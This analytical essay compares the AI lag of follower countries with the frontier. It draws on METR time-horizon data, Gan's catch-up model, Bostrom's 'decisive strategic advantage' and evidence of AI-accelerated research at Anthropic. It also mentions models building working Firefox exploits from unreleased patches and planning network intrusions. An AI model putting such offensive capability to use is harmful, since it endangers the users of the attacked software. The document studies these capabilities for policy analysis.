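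A test with the Firefox browser is a borderline case. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in a later issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. This ability has a threshold, because a follower doesn't need a better model once it has one that can turn a patch into an attack. But the attack is useful only until people update their browsers, so the follower would lose much of this ability if software companies cut the delay in delivering updates from days to hours.

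Uses can also move from one group to the other. For example, recognising a tank requires only a fixed level of capability until the enemy starts using a better model to design camouflage.

### What a lag costs in task length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. A model's time horizon is the time that skilled people need for tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that time horizons double about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. If a follower is *L* months behind, the leader's time horizon is longer by a factor of

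2^(L / 3.6)

The table shows this for a leader with a time horizon of 27 hours, and for the same countries a year later if the pace continues.

| Lag | Leader's tasks are longer by | Follower's horizon now (leader: 27 hours) | Difference now | Follower's horizon in a year (leader: 272 hours) | Difference in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours | 14.5 hours | 126 hours | 146 hours |
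| 8 months | 4.7 times | 5.8 hours | 21 hours | 58 hours | 214 hours |
| 12 months | 10 times | 2.7 hours | 24 hours | 27 hours | 245 hours |

If a follower stays the same number of months behind the leader, the ratio between them stays constant, but the difference in hours grows tenfold in a year. Whether the ratio or the difference matters depends on the question.

The lag in months is enough to predict when a follower will be able to do a particular job. A follower eight months behind will be able to do it eight months after the leader, however large the difference in hours has become.

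The ratio is the right measure when people can divide a long project into pieces and check each piece before the model starts the next. The leader can divide a 270-hour project into ten pieces of 27 hours. A follower eight months behind needs about 47 shorter pieces, and therefore nearly five times as many checks by skilled people, who are already scarce in Russia.

The difference in hours matters when the work can't be divided and the longest jobs are the most valuable. With a lag of eight months, only the leader can now do jobs that take a person between six and 27 hours. In a year, that range would be one and a half to seven working weeks. Jobs of that length could include developing a new weapon component or planning a long intrusion into a network, which are worth much more than a day's programming.

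The frontier gains a steady 14 points a year on Epoch AI's ECI scale, so a constant eight-month lag is always about nine points. The same lag therefore looks stable on this scale and ever larger on the other, and neither scale directly measures power.

### How far to trust these ratios

The doubling time seems fairly reliable for the kind of tasks METR uses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. For a lag of eight months, a 10% change either way would put the ratio between about 4 and 5.5. The time horizons themselves are much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

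The choice of period matters more. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At the slowest of these rates, a follower eight months behind can handle tasks 2.4 times shorter than the leader's, instead of 4.7 times shorter. If the recent pace is real, the same lag creates about twice as large a gap in task length as it would have at the older pace.

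Equal ratios are also not always equally hard to close. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length, so the ratios in the table are reasonable for current models.

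A more serious objection is that ordinary work is messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation gives the best models of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. This is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the internal figure grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, but he is probably right that long horizons on checkable tasks don't carry over to most jobs.

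METR's own results suggest the same. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The ratios are most relevant to work with a clear test of success, which includes breaking into computers and much programming but not advising a minister.

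METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tested more directly how much an older model slows people down. Bravansky and Mahamud randomly gave people either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released four months later, and eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If every four months brought the same gain, an engineer whose model was eight months behind would need about 3.3 times as long as one with the newest model, and an engineer whose model was a year behind would need about six times as long. This was a pilot with a single task well suited to AI, so the slowdown in most jobs is probably smaller.

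### Can the leader pull away?

These calculations assume that the leader's pace continues and that the follower keeps up with it. A lag could become decisive if the leader's AI sped up the leader's research, because better models would then let the leader advance faster than the follower.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let one project dominate the world. He argued that whether any project gets one depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, compared with the usual gap between competing projects. If the transition takes days or weeks, a project that is a few months ahead finishes it before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time. The outcome is harder to predict if the transition takes months or a few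 years, about as long as the gaps between countries today.

There is some evidence that AI already speeds up research at one leading company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on access to the company's internal information. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI probably caused most of this acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

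Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions weaken the public case, but they also suggest that Anthropic is withholding knowledge that followers would like to copy.

The assessment changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Before this update, the most bullish forecaster gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman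 researcher would arrive before 2029.

Such a large change after one heavily redacted report is a reason for caution. The forecasters say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Their record is mixed but not bad. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75%.

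Epoch AI's test of whether models can invent a training method points the other way. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, then asked models that had never seen the paper describing it to discover something as good. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time.

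Both results can be true because METR looked at a company where people choose the direction and AI does much of the work, while Epoch AI looked at models working alone. AI working under human direction is enough to make a leader faster. For a lead to keep growing by itself, models would probably need to do the inventing as well, and the models in Epoch AI's test could not. That test covered only one invention, however, and leading companies have built stronger models since.

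Even full automation of AI research need not lead to runaway progress. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that the evidence clearly supports shorter estimates of the time until AI can do AI research, but is less informative about what happens afterwards. Experiments require computing power, so a shortage of chips could hold back even a million AI researchers. Davidson still expects automation to make progress two to three times faster. A chip shortage would hurt the leader less than the followers, because the leader has more chips.

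### How a follower catches up

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a leader and a follower. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used it to study how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause frontier AI, but it also helps to explain what a lag means.

The follower advances in two ways. It does its own research, and it absorbs knowledge from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. In the simplest version, its speed is

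a + δ × G

Here *a* is the speed of the follower's own research, *G* is the gap in capability, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower has more to copy when the gap is larger.

Gan separates the calendar lag, the backward-looking measure that most estimates use, from the catch-up time, which is how long the follower would need if the leader stopped today. The catch-up time is

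T = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

The time needed to catch up is longer than the calendar lag because diffusion fades as the gap closes, and the follower has to finish through its own research. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped.

Two followers with the same lag can therefore be in very different positions. If the follower in Gan's example had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months. At the other extreme, as *a* approaches zero, the catch-up time grows without limit. A country that only copies gets closer to a leader that has stopped advancing but never catches up. China is between these cases, and Russia is much nearer the second.

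The model can also describe a leader that keeps moving. If the leader's speed is *v*, the gap settles where the two sides move equally fast, at

G = (v − a) / δ

The table starts from a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, and holds its own research constant.

| Situation | Gap in capability (today = 1) | Calendar lag |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 1 | 6 months |
| Leader moves twice as fast | 2.3 | 6.8 months |
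| Diffusion is half as strong | 2 | 12 months |
| Both | 4.5 | 13.5 months |

If the leader speeds up, the gap more than doubles but the lag grows by less than a month, because the follower has more to copy and also speeds up. If the leader withholds its models and methods, the lag doubles. A leader that did both would be much harder to follow than one that only sped up. The table may understate how far behind the follower would be, since new methods could require more chips than the follower has, even if it knows how they work.

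In the pause that Gan is mainly interested in, both countries keep adding chips, so a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to catch up at the start but only 5.7 months two years later. The other side would have less time to notice and respond, and would have to pay for closer monitoring. In Gan's example, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months.

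The precise numbers deserve little weight. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and the 81% follows from those assumptions rather than from any measurement of diffusion. The model also counts being overtaken as a strategic loss but includes no account of how a lead in capability becomes power.

One of Gan's assumptions shows how Bostrom's argument could apply to a lag of months. Gan assumes that AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Progress accelerates so much that the leader reaches the halfway point after about 15 months and finishes three months later. A follower that stayed six months behind would then be only at month 12, not yet halfway.

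### Why leads might not last

Abiri argues that a lead in AI is not worth dropping safety rules for, because such leads do not last. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He also argues that racing without safeguards gives adversaries the same dangerous tools, so the leader ends up less secure.

This view has some historical support. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, a much longer lead than any in AI today. It did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

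Abiri is largely right about abilities that developers publish, although percentages of a test score are a poor measure of the gap between two countries. The argument is weaker for chips. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. A follower has to build its own data centres, so a lead in hardware takes years to close. That lead matters more as AI does more of the research, because every AI system doing research needs chips to run on.

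Abiri's argument is also weaker if leaders withhold their models, because it depends on them continuing to release what they build. The American lead in atomic weapons lasted four years from 1945, partly because the government kept its methods secret, but spies still passed some of them to Moscow.

A small experiment suggests another reason why a better model may not bring power. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had 11 AI agents play a game in which each agent repeatedly chooses one of two sides, and the agents on the less crowded side win. Some agents ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the rest ran the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The two models are about nine points apart on the ECI, or roughly eight months of frontier progress.

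A single agent with the stronger model had a small and noisy advantage. With two or three such agents the advantage disappeared, and with six they did worse than the agents with the weaker model. Copies of the same model tended to make the same choice, so they crowded onto one side.

This was a pilot with one pair of models, using a game in which players do worse when they act alike. Financial trading and choosing where to attack an enemy who expects the obvious place both work partly this way, but finding a software flaw does not. The result is most relevant to followers who share a model. If Russia and Ukraine both plan with Qwen, each can run its own copy to guess what the other will do.

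### When following fails, and the first signs

Following is most likely to fail when the leader can use its head start to do something the follower can't later undo. For example, the leader could use a model it has not released to find and fix flaws in its own networks while keeping its access to the follower's. To do this, the United States would need a large enough lead in one field, a willingness to use it, and a follower whose defences depend on older models, but it would not need superhuman AI.

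The follower could also fail more slowly. If AI speeds up the leader's research and the leader stops sharing, the follower falls further behind each year without any single defeat. It would lose mainly in intelligence, cyber operations and weapons development, where its opponents have the newer models.

The usual measure of lag, in months, would be slow to show the leader pulling away. Suppose a follower is eight months behind when the leader doubles its speed from 14 to 28 ECI points a year, and the follower can't go faster than 14. For the next eight months, the follower passes levels that the leader reached at the old speed, so its measured lag stays at eight months, while the gap in points grows from about nine to 19. The lag in months starts to rise only after that, and a year later it is 14 months.

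Frontier progress may have begun to accelerate. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues report 174 for Fable 5.2 in November, a gain of nearly 12 points in five months, about twice the earlier pace. Two scores with margins of around three points each are weak evidence, but the lags measured in the summer could not have shown such a change.

A follower should therefore look first at the gap in points and on private tests, then at the lag in months. It might also notice that leading companies keep adding chips while releasing fewer of their best models, or that opponents have already fixed more of the flaws its own models find. Russia would see much of this second-hand, because its new models come mainly from China. An early sign in Moscow could be that each new Qwen or Kimi improves on the last as much as before but succeeds less often against well-defended Western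 networks.
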